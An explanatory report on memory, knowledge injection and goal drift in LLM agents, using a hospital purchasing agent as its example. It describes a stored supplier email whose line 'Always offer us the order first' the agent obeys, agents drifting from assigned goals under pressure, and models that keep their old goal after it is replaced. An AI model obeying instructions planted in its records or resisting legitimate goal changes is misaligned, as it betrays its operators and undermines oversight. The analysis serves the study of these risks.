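The system answered 94.4% of 54 questions correctly when the input was clean, but only 19.4% of 36 when it was adversarial, with missing words, fillers or unstated subjects. Over all 132 cases, it was correct 57.6% of the time. With so few cases in each group, the true rate could plausibly be from 85% to 98% for clean inputs and from 10% to 35% for adversarial ones. Most extraction errors came from misidentifying the relation, which the adapters got right only 47.3% of the time. The system failed all 16 cases where one sentence had several subjects or objects, and such sentences are common in supplier emails. It can also inject only one token, so it can't yet handle an answer such as "New York".

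Wind tested one model and did not compare the method with retrieval or fine-tuning. The experiment shows that this kind of injection can work, but gives no reason to prefer it to putting "Mark is a doctor" in the context.

### In what sense the model is still frozen

In all these designs the base weights stay the same, and detaching the module restores the original model exactly. This can also be true of LoRA, which is usually classed as fine-tuning. LoRA adds the product of two small trained matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix W, which gives W + BA. If developers keep BA separate, they can remove it at any time. Whether a component can be removed is therefore a poor guide to how the model behaves while it is attached.

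A more useful test is whether the model still responds to the same context in the same way. With MEMO it does, because the module only adds text to the context, and the hospital can log every question and answer. The other designs change the response. In a blended system with λ above one half, a token that the module gives a probability of 1 is always the top choice, whatever the frozen model predicts. ResMem changed the model's top choice at only 4.2% of steps, but that reflects its training, and the design would allow a differently trained module to change far more.

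A module can also change how a model treats evidence, as in TokenMem, the add-on by Yu and colleagues that processes records separately. Its records are ordinary text, and a small trained gate at each layer controls how strongly they affect the model. Part of the training uses deliberately false passages so that the model learns to follow the record even when it contradicts what the weights encode.

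With this gate, Qwen3-14B followed false science passages 83.5% of the time, compared with 19.1% when the passages were in the prompt. With correct passages, all five models were less accurate than with ordinary retrieval. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.7% on medical questions, below the 68.8% it scored with no passages. An auditor could read every record without finding the cause, because the change is in the gate.

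The contents of a trained module are just as hard to inspect. Staff can question MEMO's memory model, but its answers don't show everything stored in its weights. Prometheus Mind is a partial exception because its slots are labeled and its values correspond to known words. With the other designs, the hospital would have to treat each retrained module as a new version of the agent and test it again. Because the base model is frozen, the hospital still has a reliable version to go back to.

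### Slow updates to the core

Dorovatas and colleagues propose letting the base model change too, but only rarely. New experience would go into a long-term store immediately. Once enough had built up, the system would replay it during idle periods and train general lessons into the core weights. They compare this to human memory, in which the hippocampus records events quickly and the cortex learns from them slowly, partly during sleep.

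The purchasing agent would keep a withdrawn licence as a record in its store. After dozens of withdrawals, a weight update might teach the model to check open orders, substitutes and budget notes whenever it loses a supplier.

The paper argues that each simpler approach has a serious weakness. A store of separate records either grows without limit or loses details when the system compresses it. A trained module that keeps learning can forget old material, which only moves catastrophic forgetting to another component. Frequent updates to the core model take a lot of compute and are unstable. Updating it rarely reduces the damage, and the paper suggests reducing it further by changing only the relevant part of the network and by training on the model's own outputs.

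The paper proposes a plan but reports no experiment on the complete system. The puzzle results give the plan some support, although Qwen had a stronger model to learn from.

Slow updates would also give up some of the control that a frozen core provides, because deleting a record would not remove what the weights had learned from it. Dorovatas and colleagues suggest that the store could compress or drop records once the core has absorbed them, but the hospital would then lose the evidence it needs to check whether a lesson was right. Developers could keep the original core and train each update as a separate adapter, but Dorovatas and colleagues warn that combining many such adapters is still difficult.

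## What external memory costs compared with weight updates

If the hospital keeps new knowledge in an external store, it pays a little for every order its agent handles, because the model has to read the retrieved records each time. A weight update costs a large sum once, and the model then works without those records. Which option is cheaper depends mainly on how many orders the agent handles before the knowledge changes again.

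### The two bills

Writing a record costs almost nothing. The main expense of external memory is having the model read retrieved text, since model providers charge for every token. Search and storage usually add little. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its price list in November 2026, lists $2.50 for 1,000 searches of stored files and $0.10 a day for each gigabyte after the first, which is free. A hospital's contracts and notes would probably fit in that first gigabyte.

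Consolidation can cost more. Suppose a nightly run reads a million tokens and writes 100,000. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, the run costs $12. OpenAI takes 40% off background work that can wait eight hours, which lowers the cost to $7.20 a night, or about $2,600 a year.

Retrieval also takes time. When Lu and colleagues added it to a seven-billion-parameter model, the wait for the first token rose from 32 to 135 milliseconds, and output speed fell from 53 to 25 tokens per second. A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters for a medicines order, but it grows if the agent searches several times, because each search requires another run of the model.

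To update the weights, the hospital pays to prepare data, train the model and test the agent. OpenAI lists a price of $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, an older model, so training twice on a one-million-token manual and ten paraphrased copies would cost $550. The staff time to prepare the data and retest the agent would probably cost far more. The hospital can't limit the tests to the new material, because a weight update can also change the agent's answers on other subjects.

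### The break-even point

A weight update pays for itself after N queries, where

N = (training cost + testing cost) / (retrieved tokens per query × price per token)

If the agent retrieves 5,000 tokens per query and the provider charges $10 per million tokens, the retrieved text costs $0.05 per query. A weight update that costs $50,000, including data preparation, would then break even after one million queries.

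Current prices for the strongest models are slightly lower. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens; Claude Fable 5.2's predecessor cost $10. The table applies the formula to the same 5,000 tokens and $50,000 update.

| Model and type of input | Price per million tokens | Cost per query | Break-even number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, ordinary input | $8.00 | $0.04 | 1.25 million |
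| GPT-6.2 Sol, ordinary input | $2.00 | $0.01 | 5 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, cached input | $0.40 | $0.002 | 25 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2, cached input | $0.20 | $0.001 | 50 million |

Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed and can reuse. It has to be identical each time and come at the start of the context, so caching suits the purchasing rules, which every order needs, better than passages that differ from order to order.

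The first query also costs more because it fills the cache. OpenAI charges $20 per million tokens to keep text for 12 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, so 5,000 tokens cost $0.10 for the first query and $0.002 for each later one, compared with $0.04 per query without the cache. Caching is cheaper in total from the third query within 12 hours.

Retrieved text costs more with agents because they run the model several times per order, and each run includes the whole context again. If an agent needs ten runs after retrieving 5,000 tokens, the retrieved text costs $0.40 per order, and the weight update breaks even after only 125,000 orders. With a 30-minute cache, which costs $10 per million tokens to fill, the ten runs cost about $0.07 and the break-even point rises to about 735,000 orders.

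If the hospital's agent handles 200 orders a day, a year of retrieved text would cost about $5,000 with caching, so a $50,000 update would take ten years to pay for itself. If the rules changed every month, the hospital would spend $600,000 a year on twelve updates to save that $5,000. A company that ran the same agent for hundreds of hospitals could break even, but only on knowledge that all the hospitals share and that stays the same for long enough.

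The formula also favours the update by assuming that training makes all 5,000 retrieved tokens unnecessary. An agent that has learned the purchasing rules would still need to look up this week's prices. If training removes only 2,000 of the 5,000 tokens, the hospital needs two and a half times as many queries to break even.

### Adding facts by retrieval and by training

The calculation assumes that the agent performs equally well with retrieval and with weight updates, but in direct comparisons it often doesn't. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested three small models on 910 questions about events that happened after their training. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on events from 2024, using questions that require combining facts. The table gives the percentage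 of correct answers for Mistral 7B, which both papers tested.

| How Mistral 7B received the facts | Events of 2023 | Events of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 48.1 | 27.6 |
| Retrieval | 87.5 | 65.4 |
| Further training on the articles | 50.4 | 32.0 |
| Further training with ten paraphrases | 58.8 | – |
| Training on questions and answers | – | 81.3 |

Simply training on the articles taught the model very little. In the earlier test, Llama 2's score fell from 35.3% to 21.9%. All three models in that test also scored lower with further training and retrieval together than with retrieval alone.

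Training on questions and answers did best in the 2024 test, with all three models scoring between 81% and 88%. But the comparison favored this method. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the practice questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions from the same passages, so the practice questions probably covered many of the tested facts. The training also taught the models the multiple-choice format, and they may have learned to spot patterns in machine-written questions. Still, the result shows that models learn facts more easily from questions and answers than from plain articles.

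Training a model on many rewordings of the articles can close much of the gap with retrieval. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama 2 model on 117 news articles. They produced up to 40 sets of variations, written in simple language, in the style of an encyclopedia, in terse and difficult prose, or as questions and answers. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of variations until it was close to that of retrieving the best-matching article.

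Without the question-and-answer versions, which may have resembled the test, training only came close to matching a weaker form of retrieval that used short passages. Llama 2 could write useful variations itself, so the method doesn't depend on a stronger model. But the update takes more computation, because the developers have to generate all these versions and train on them. The hospital would have to repeat this for each new set of rules.

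These models are all small and old by current standards. Current models use retrieved text much better, which should help retrieval, but they may also learn more from each training example. Nobody has published an equally direct comparison for the strongest commercial models.

### What models can do with what they learned

Recalling a fact is easier than using it in a new way. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information in its context and through fine-tuning. In one test, the training sentences gave a fictional celebrity's name before a description, such as the film the person had directed. The model then had to pick the name that matched a description.

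Gemini was almost always right when the sentences were in its context, but almost always wrong, and well below chance, after fine-tuning on them. It chose the names of other celebrities, whose descriptions had come before their names in training. At the hospital, a model fine-tuned on "Supplier A makes the backup antibiotic" might similarly fail when asked who makes the backup antibiotic.

Putting the facts in context also worked better than fine-tuning on syllogisms with invented words. For example, given that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. The advantage was smaller on a larger set of facts about 110 invented categories. Fine-tuning could handle some reversals in that set, perhaps because other facts in it pointed to the same answer. Neither method did well when the model was given only the broader group a category belonged to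 and had to infer everything else about it.

Lampinen and colleagues then used context to improve fine-tuning. They put the training documents in the model's context, asked it to write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set matched or beat learning from context in many of the tests. The documents already contained the information, but the model could use it more easily once it was explicit. In the cost formula, this moves work from every query to the one-time training term.

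Fine-tuning is good at learning a pattern from many examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested 18 open models on invented languages. In one such language, a string like "3 1 6 5 9 8 7" might be grammatical, but changing one digit could make it ungrammatical. The models received up to 1,024 grammatical strings, either in context or as training data. A model passed if it gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones.

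Fine-tuning was generally better than in-context learning at recognising new strings from the same language, although a few models did nearly as well in context. The two methods performed equally on other languages, and worked only when the new language was close to the original. In-context results also varied much more between models and depended on which symbols the language used. The comparison used the same data for both methods but did not match their computing, because fine-tuning does most of its computing before the first query, while in-context learning does it at every query.

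The invented-language experiment tests how well a model learns patterns from many similar examples, while the celebrity experiment tests how well it works out what one statement implies. A licence withdrawal is more like the celebrity experiment, because the agent has to use one new fact in several ways. Learning to recognise suspicious invoices from thousands of past ones would be more like learning a language. The trained network described earlier, which improved on unseen puzzles, had also practised on many examples.

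### Forgetting

A weight update may also damage abilities that the hospital still needs. Abonizio and colleagues checked for such damage with seven tests of reading, science and common sense. Average accuracy generally fell with more training, but a small amount of training raised it, possibly because of how the tests scored the answers.

Retrieval also lowered accuracy. When the researchers placed an unrelated news article before each question in those seven tests, accuracy fell further than with all but one of the training methods. An agent that decides when to search should avoid much of this distraction, and removing the irrelevant text restores the model's accuracy at once. After a harmful weight update, however, the hospital would have to return to the old weights and lose the new knowledge as well.

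Damage from training can also be uneven. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, further training on Wikipedia raised Mistral 7B's score on one set of general questions by 4.8 points but lowered it on another by 8.5, so averaging the two would obscure much of the loss.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes two common ways to limit forgetting. Developers can mix old training data with the new, which means paying to train on the old data again, or they can use LoRA, which keeps the original weights. But in tests by Lu and colleagues, LoRA lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on one question set by 7.6 points, slightly more than training all the weights did.

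### Moving memory to a new model

The hospital will probably replace its model within a few years. A weight update applies to only one model, so the developers would have to train the successor again, but a new model can read the old model's notes. Letta, the company behind MemGPT, made this a central argument for text memory in December 2025. It wrote, "The weights are temporary," and it expects an agent's memories to become more valuable than any model that uses them.

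Another difficulty, according to Letta, is that a company with millions of users could leak private information from one user to another if it trains one shared model on everybody's experience. Training a separate model for each user avoids this but is hard to manage. Text memory can be stored separately for each user while everybody uses the same weights. *Panini* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument for text, which is that training mixes knowledge and skills in the same weights.

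There is some evidence that one model can use another's notes. GLM's notes helped the small Qwen model with familiar puzzles far more than Qwen's own notes did, though GLM is the stronger model. A new model may interpret an old note differently or need different instructions, as Anthropic's experiments with several generations of Claude showed. The hospital can copy its text over at almost no cost, but it still has to test how the new model uses it. If the new system uses a different encoder, the software also has to compute new vectors for every record.

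Letta sells software for agents with text memory, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. It has also acknowledged a weakness: in June 2026, it wrote that models are excellent at using context but don't reliably write notes that will help with later tasks, so an agent's memory can deteriorate over time.

Another objection, from people who expect weight updates to be necessary, is that models are poor at handling many interrelated facts in context, even if they can find each one. A pharmacist with ten years of experience can notice that an order looks odd without rereading her notes, because her judgement already combines what she learned from thousands of cases. A frozen model has to rebuild that understanding from its records every time.

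Suppose a model had trained only on text from a century ago. Developers could put many modern physics papers in its context, or they could train it on modern physics. Training would probably make it much better at producing new physics, because later ideas build on earlier ones, and a model relying on its context would have to learn both from the papers.

This is an intuition, but some measurements are consistent with it. As described earlier, models do badly when the answer depends on the whole of a long context. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemini only an eighth of the documents in their largest sets, partly because longer contexts caused interference. However, the latest models have mastered unfamiliar video games with frozen weights, so the amount they can learn from context is still growing. The essay *When Memories Get Good* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates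 for most practical purposes. That seems right for the hospital's changing licences and prices, but much less certain for expertise that takes years to build.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Letta expects that developers will eventually use the stored text to produce training data and train some memories into the weights, because reading long contexts is expensive. If they still have the text, they can do this again for each new model. The hospital would pay for the training again but wouldn't have to collect the knowledge a second time.

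### What leading laboratories deploy

In early 2026, Lawfare reported that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Laboratories offered memory features instead. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes weight updates as a separate cycle in which a company trains, tests and then releases a new version. Text memory has become standard in software for agents. Letta lists Claude Code among the harnesses in which memory management and consolidation between sessions are now central features.

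Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, is a well-known exception. Several times a day, it updates the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, according to Lawfare. This fits the cost formula because a very large number of users share each update. The model also does one narrow job, and it learns from users as a group, so it isn't adapted to individual programmers.

OpenAI has reduced customers' access to weight updates. In May 2026, it told developers that it was changing the availability of its self-serve fine-tuning, which is now closed to new users. Existing active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to an email quoted in the forum post *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Their fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the base models.

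Google still lets customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA, according to Transformer, and anyone with enough computing power can train an open model. A hospital that wanted a weight update would therefore have to compare the models it can train with those it can only use with an external memory store. If the best models are in the second group, the hospital could spend less on retrieved tokens but end up with a worse purchasing agent.

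## How new information can change what an agent pursues

Suppose the hospital's agent stops ordering antibiotics from its cheapest supplier and switches to a faster, more expensive one. It may have read that the cheap supplier lost its licence, in which case it has learned a fact and still pursues approved medicines at the lowest cost. Or it may now put speed ahead of cost, perhaps because its memory store has filled with complaints about late deliveries. The head pharmacist would welcome the first explanation and worry about the second, but the orders look the same either way.

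It isn't obvious that a language model has beliefs or goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a practical definition, under which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. An agent's beliefs, goals and actions are linked, so an observer who knows two of the three can guess the third. Animals' drives are fairly clear, so their actions reveal something about their beliefs, but a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain.

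### Beliefs and goals that predict the same choices

In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

Σ_s p(s) · u(s, a)

Here s is a possible state of the world, p(s) is the probability the agent gives it, and u(s, a) is the value of taking action a in that state. Now take any other set of probabilities p′, all above zero, and define new utilities:

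u′(s, a) = u(s, a) · p(s) / p′(s)

When p′ multiplies u′, the p′ cancels out. Every action keeps the same expected utility, so the two agents always make the same choices.

Suppose the purchasing agent at first thought the cheap supplier was 80% likely to have a licence. An order from that supplier was worth 10 with a licence and 0 without one, and an order from the fast supplier was worth 6 either way. The agent therefore preferred the cheap supplier, with an expected value of 8 against 6. The table gives two explanations of the later switch, with invented numbers.

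| | The belief changed | The goal changed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the cheap supplier is licensed | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Value of the cheap supplier, if licensed | 10 | 2.5 |
| Value of the cheap supplier, if unlicensed | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the fast supplier, if cheap one is licensed | 6 | 1.5 |
| Value of the fast supplier, if cheap one is unlicensed | 6 | 24 |
| Expected value of the cheap supplier | 2 | 2 |
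| Expected value of the fast supplier | 6 | 6 |

The agent in the last column ignored the licence notice and switched because it now cares much more about what happens if the licence is missing. Further evidence about the licence would not distinguish the two agents if they interpret it in the same way, because it would multiply the matching terms in both sums by the same factor.

Some goal changes are easier to detect. The formula multiplies the value of every option within a state by the same number, so it never changes how those options rank. The pharmacist can therefore offer the agent two suppliers that are both certainly licensed, one fast and one cheap, to see whether it now prefers speed. But no one can tell from choices alone whether an agent considers a state more likely or just gives it more weight.

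### Evidence that separates them

Economists call this the identification problem. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, traces it to letters between the decision theorists Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage. Savage admitted that the problem was serious but said he could live with it for the time being. In Tsakas's example, a woman's husband is paralysed and may recover. Extra money would mean more to her if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery reflect both how likely she thinks it is and how much she would value the winnings. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, shows that with two states, any belief strictly between 0 and 1 fits the same choices.

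The usual solution is to assume the agent has no stake in which state is true. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) points out that this is harmless if the aim is only to predict the same kind of choice. But the pharmacist wants to know more than that, and a purchasing agent does have a stake in whether its supplier is licensed.

Tsakas instead asks for bets on something related in which the agent has no stake. The pharmacist could tell the agent about a message saying that the licence is valid, with a 50% chance that the message is pure noise. She then asks how likely it is to be noise, first supposing that the licence is valid and then supposing that it isn't. If the agent's answers are a and b, its belief m that the supplier is licensed follows from

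m · (1 − a)/a + (1 − m) · (1 − b)/b = 1

Answers of 20% and 80% give an m of 0.2, which matches the agent whose belief changed. If the other agent considered the message equally strong evidence, it would answer about 45% and 93%. The method assumes that agents handle probabilities consistently, which language models may not do.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze with a key and a locked door. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate the model's beliefs from its internal activity, and inferred its preferences from its moves. They measured how much value each move lost compared with the best move under those beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 once the model had reasoned before moving, even though its estimated beliefs about its position became less precise.

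In three examined failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still moved into it. A bad choice therefore doesn't always come from a false belief or a wrong goal. The method for inferring preferences is still rough. The inferred preferences predicted only 45% of unseen moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions.

Smith and colleagues recommend testing a model in closely related situations, but warn that a changed prompt may either change its beliefs or start a role-play. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop that identity. In less plausible scenarios, Gemini almost always dropped its assigned role when they told it to stop role-playing.

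A frozen agent makes such tests easier, because the hospital can run a copy without the licence notice. If the copy goes back to the cheap supplier, the notice caused the switch. If it keeps using the fast one, the cause is probably something else in the memory store.

### Records that the model reads as instructions

Retrieved records share the context with the goal text, so they can change the agent's effective goal. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent's memory as holding its beliefs, experience, commitments and goals. The model may also mistake a record meant as information for a command.

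Suppose an agent saves a supplier's email that includes the line "Always offer us the order first". Months later, retrieval brings the email into the context and the agent complies. It has gained a new aim, favouring this supplier, which lasts as long as retrieval keeps returning the email.

The risk is greater if the line is in a file that loads every session. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the OpenClaw harness automatically adds some files to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. One of these files tells the agent to read its memory and character files before doing anything else.

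Repeating the goal text should help when a record openly contradicts it, if the model prioritizes its system prompt. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message. GPT-5.1 always followed the system prompt, but several other models usually followed the message. Repetition would help less with the supplier's email, because offering a company the first chance at an order doesn't obviously conflict with buying at the lowest cost.

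### Copying past behaviour

An agent's log can influence it without containing any instructions, because language models continue patterns and a long record of past actions is a pattern. Suppose an agent placed 200 express orders during a shortage. If those orders fill its context after the shortage ends, it may place another. Its effective goal has then shifted towards speed, although no record states that goal.

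Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for the cause of such drift in language models managing a simulated share portfolio. Replacing the earlier part of the session with one token repeated to the same length mostly caused little drift. When they replaced the agents' own earlier replies with nonsense sentences, the agents strayed more from their task as the number of these sentences grew. This suggests that copying matters more than distance from the goal text, although most of the correlations behind this finding were not statistically significant.

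The copied behaviour can also come from another agent. Menon and colleagues found that newer models often continued the drift in a weaker model's log, even when they could identify the right goal. Repeating the goal has limited value for a model that can already identify it, but an exact instruction can do more. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal much better when the prompt required it to use the whole budget, including shares it already held. The hospital could write "Use standard delivery unless stock will run out within three days", and keep old express orders out of the context unless the agent needs them.

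### Subgoals that outlast their purpose

Suppose the hospital tells the agent to cut spending for three months to pay for a new vaccine fridge. The agent writes dozens of notes on how to save money, few of which mention the fridge. After the three months, retrieval still returns these notes, and the agent keeps cutting spending. It now treats saving money as a goal in itself, which Arike and colleagues call intrinsification.

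One experiment tested an early form of this by telling agents to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then to reduce emissions. The agents generally drifted more after a longer profit phase. They were also worse at selling their old shares than at buying the right new ones. At the hospital, an agent that drifted this way might fail to restore old stock levels, which is harder to notice than a bad order.

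Forcefully worded goals nearly eliminated drift when outside messages pressed these agents to change course, but they were not enough after the agents had pursued a subgoal. The agents used models from 2024, the best of which already drifted very little. The finding still makes sense, because an agent can resist pressure by continuing what it was doing, but it has to stop to end a subgoal. Storing each subgoal with its purpose and end date would probably help more, so that retrieving "cut spending" also retrieves "until 30 June, to pay for the fridge".

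### Notes about the agent's character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, notes about the agent's personality can affect which character the model simulates. For example, the note "I am a decisive buyer who never wastes time" might make the purchasing agent faster at ordering but also less careful with contracts.

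Some agents write such notes themselves. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 agents in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each agent had a fixed original profile of its values, moral limits, personality and goals, and a copy it could revise after reflecting on its memories. In a pilot study, 27 of the 111 moral limits that agents added were about self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

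Ng and colleagues caution that a new self-description doesn't show that an agent's values or behaviour have changed. The agents were prompted to compare their old and current profiles, which may have suggested that they ought to change.

A small experiment by Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, measured behaviour instead. It gave GPT-4.1 mini a self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers in place of a careful one. The agent then built up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. On a scale of decisiveness, it scored 7.0, compared with 2.0 for the careful original. When Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4. The share of the shift that remained was

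(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Restoring the goal text may therefore have little effect while the memories stay in place. But the test used only five tasks, and it doesn't show whether the memories changed the agent's character or only its beliefs. The agent may have kept its goal of serving users and learned that they liked quick answers.

The position of the text also matters. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes the system prompt as an especially reliable place to keep an agent's identity stable. When a character description is no longer in the system prompt, the agent's identity depends on how the conversation goes, even if the description still appears in the conversation. The hospital should therefore keep the goal in the system prompt and remove misleading character notes, rather than add reminders to the conversation.

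### When the concepts in the goal change

New information can also change what an agent's goal means without changing its wording. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, or ontology. If the agent adopts a better model that lacks those things, its goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might define temperature by the movement of atoms and aim to keep a room at a certain temperature. In quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, so the agent needs a new way to interpret its goal. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the motives that depended on it.

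De Blanc's solution is to translate each state in the new model into one or more states in the old one:

u_new(s) = Σ_o φ(o | s) · u_old(o)

Here s is a state in the new model, o is a state in the old one, and φ(o | s) is the degree to which s corresponds to o. A program searches for the translation that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions.

He tested it on an agent that models its world as a corridor with four positions and has the goal of being at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that there are five positions. The program matched the ends correctly and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones, so the agent's goal remained the right-hand end, as a person would expect.

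The same translation is less clear for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand one step from the right-hand end, the matching position in the new corridor would be worth 1, but the middle position would be worth about 0.5, even though it may not satisfy the goal at all. De Blanc also describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

At the hospital, "in stock" might mean that a medicine is on the shelf. Then a supplier offers to reserve medicines in its own warehouse and deliver them within four hours. If the agent counts reserved medicines as in stock, it can empty the shelves while following its goal text exactly. Repeating that text wouldn't help, because the disagreement is about what "in stock" means. The pharmacist would have to redefine the term or explain its purpose, for example that a nurse must be able to get the medicine within ten minutes.

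A language model interprets "in stock" using its training and the records in its context, not an explicit table of states that could be translated. A few records that use the term loosely could therefore change how the model interprets it without anyone deciding to change it. A small change would be hard to notice because most orders would still look sensible.

### Changes the hospital would want

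Some of these changes are desirable. Suppose the pharmacist adds a note explaining that "lowest cost" includes the cost of medicines the hospital has to throw away. A large pack costs €0.80 per dose and a small one €1.00, but half of the large pack usually expires, so each dose used from it costs €1.60. The agent should now buy small packs, because sticking to its earlier reading of the goal text would cost the hospital more.

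The agent can be described as uncertain about what its instructions mean and learning more about them. If it gives a 90% chance that "cost" means the purchase price and a 10% chance that it includes waste, the large pack has an expected cost of €0.88 per dose, and the agent orders it. If the note reverses those odds, the large pack's expected cost rises to €1.52, and the agent orders the small pack. It is trying to do what the pharmacist meant in both cases, though an observer who saw only the orders might conclude that its goal had changed.

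Making an agent resist every change would also carry risks. Menon and colleagues warn that agents which hold firmly to a goal may be harder to correct, and that any deceptive ones could pursue a hidden aim for longer. When they replaced the goal in the system prompt partway through a session in one test, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, apparently because they kept following their earlier behaviour. Following earlier behaviour can therefore make an agent miss a legitimate change of goal as well as drift away from the right one.

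On a much larger scale, *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution determined to keep its values from ever changing might have to forbid all reasoning that could change them, which would end progress in philosophy.

The hospital therefore needs its agent to change how it interprets its goal when the pharmacist writes a note explaining what she meant by "cost", but not when the same sentence appears in an email from a company that sells small packs. If the record doesn't show who wrote the sentence, the model may be influenced equally in both cases.

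## Experiments on goal and belief drift from accumulated context

A misleading email in the store changes the hospital agent's orders only if it influences the model. To measure how much such material influences models, researchers give an agent a clear goal, fill its context or store with other text, and then count how often it makes each choice.

### The simulated trading firm

Much of this work builds on the share-trading simulation from the previous section. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put a language model in charge of a fictional firm's portfolio. The system prompt told the model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent received new prices and a budget and used tools to trade. The researchers divided the shares into two groups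 so that money spent on one goal could not be spent on the other.

The agent also received news of more successful rivals, emails from unhappy investors and distracting technical questions. None of these messages told it to change its goal. Once it began to stray, it received news stories praising its new direction. An email arguing that higher profits would help pension funds worked better than a blunt demand, which suggests that the pressure relied on the models' trained helpfulness.

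The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that has no pressure:

drift = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the fraction of the available budget that the agent spends on the right group of shares in the baseline run, and φ_e is the same fraction under pressure. If the agent spends 80% of its budget on the right shares in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. Negative results count as zero. A second score measures inaction, the agent's failure to sell the wrong shares it already holds.

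The four models date from 2024, so their scores don't measure current models. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift after 30 quarters was between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. The more capable models drifted more on the profit goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The forceful wording described earlier reduced drift in all four models.

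The subgoal test from the previous section required agents to switch from profit back to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying the right shares in all 240 runs, even after a profit phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. When the researchers combined this test with outside pressure and asked the agents at the end what their goal was, GPT-4o mini named a wrong one in most runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Asking these models about their goal would therefore have revealed much of the drift.

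The experiment with nonsense replies pointed to copying as a cause of drift, but a high drift score could come from an agent that had stopped working properly rather than one that had adopted a new goal. An agent that copied the nonsense would stop using its trading tools, and the score counts the unspent budget as drift.

Arike and colleagues also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted slightly when it continued one by GPT-4o mini. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

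### Taking over another agent's drift

Menon and colleagues repeated the simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested the last two both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Their score depends on the current portfolio:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (S − M) / T

S is the money in shares that fit the assigned goal, M is the money in other shares, and T is the total budget. If 70% of the budget is in shares that fit the goal and 30% is in others, (S − M)/T is 0.4 and the portfolio scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.3. An agent that has drifted can return to a score of zero by selling the shares that don't fit the goal.

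Over 30 quarters of pressure, these newer models showed minor fluctuations at most. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini generally moved even further from the assigned goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually seemed to identify the right goal but had trouble returning to it within ten quarters. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

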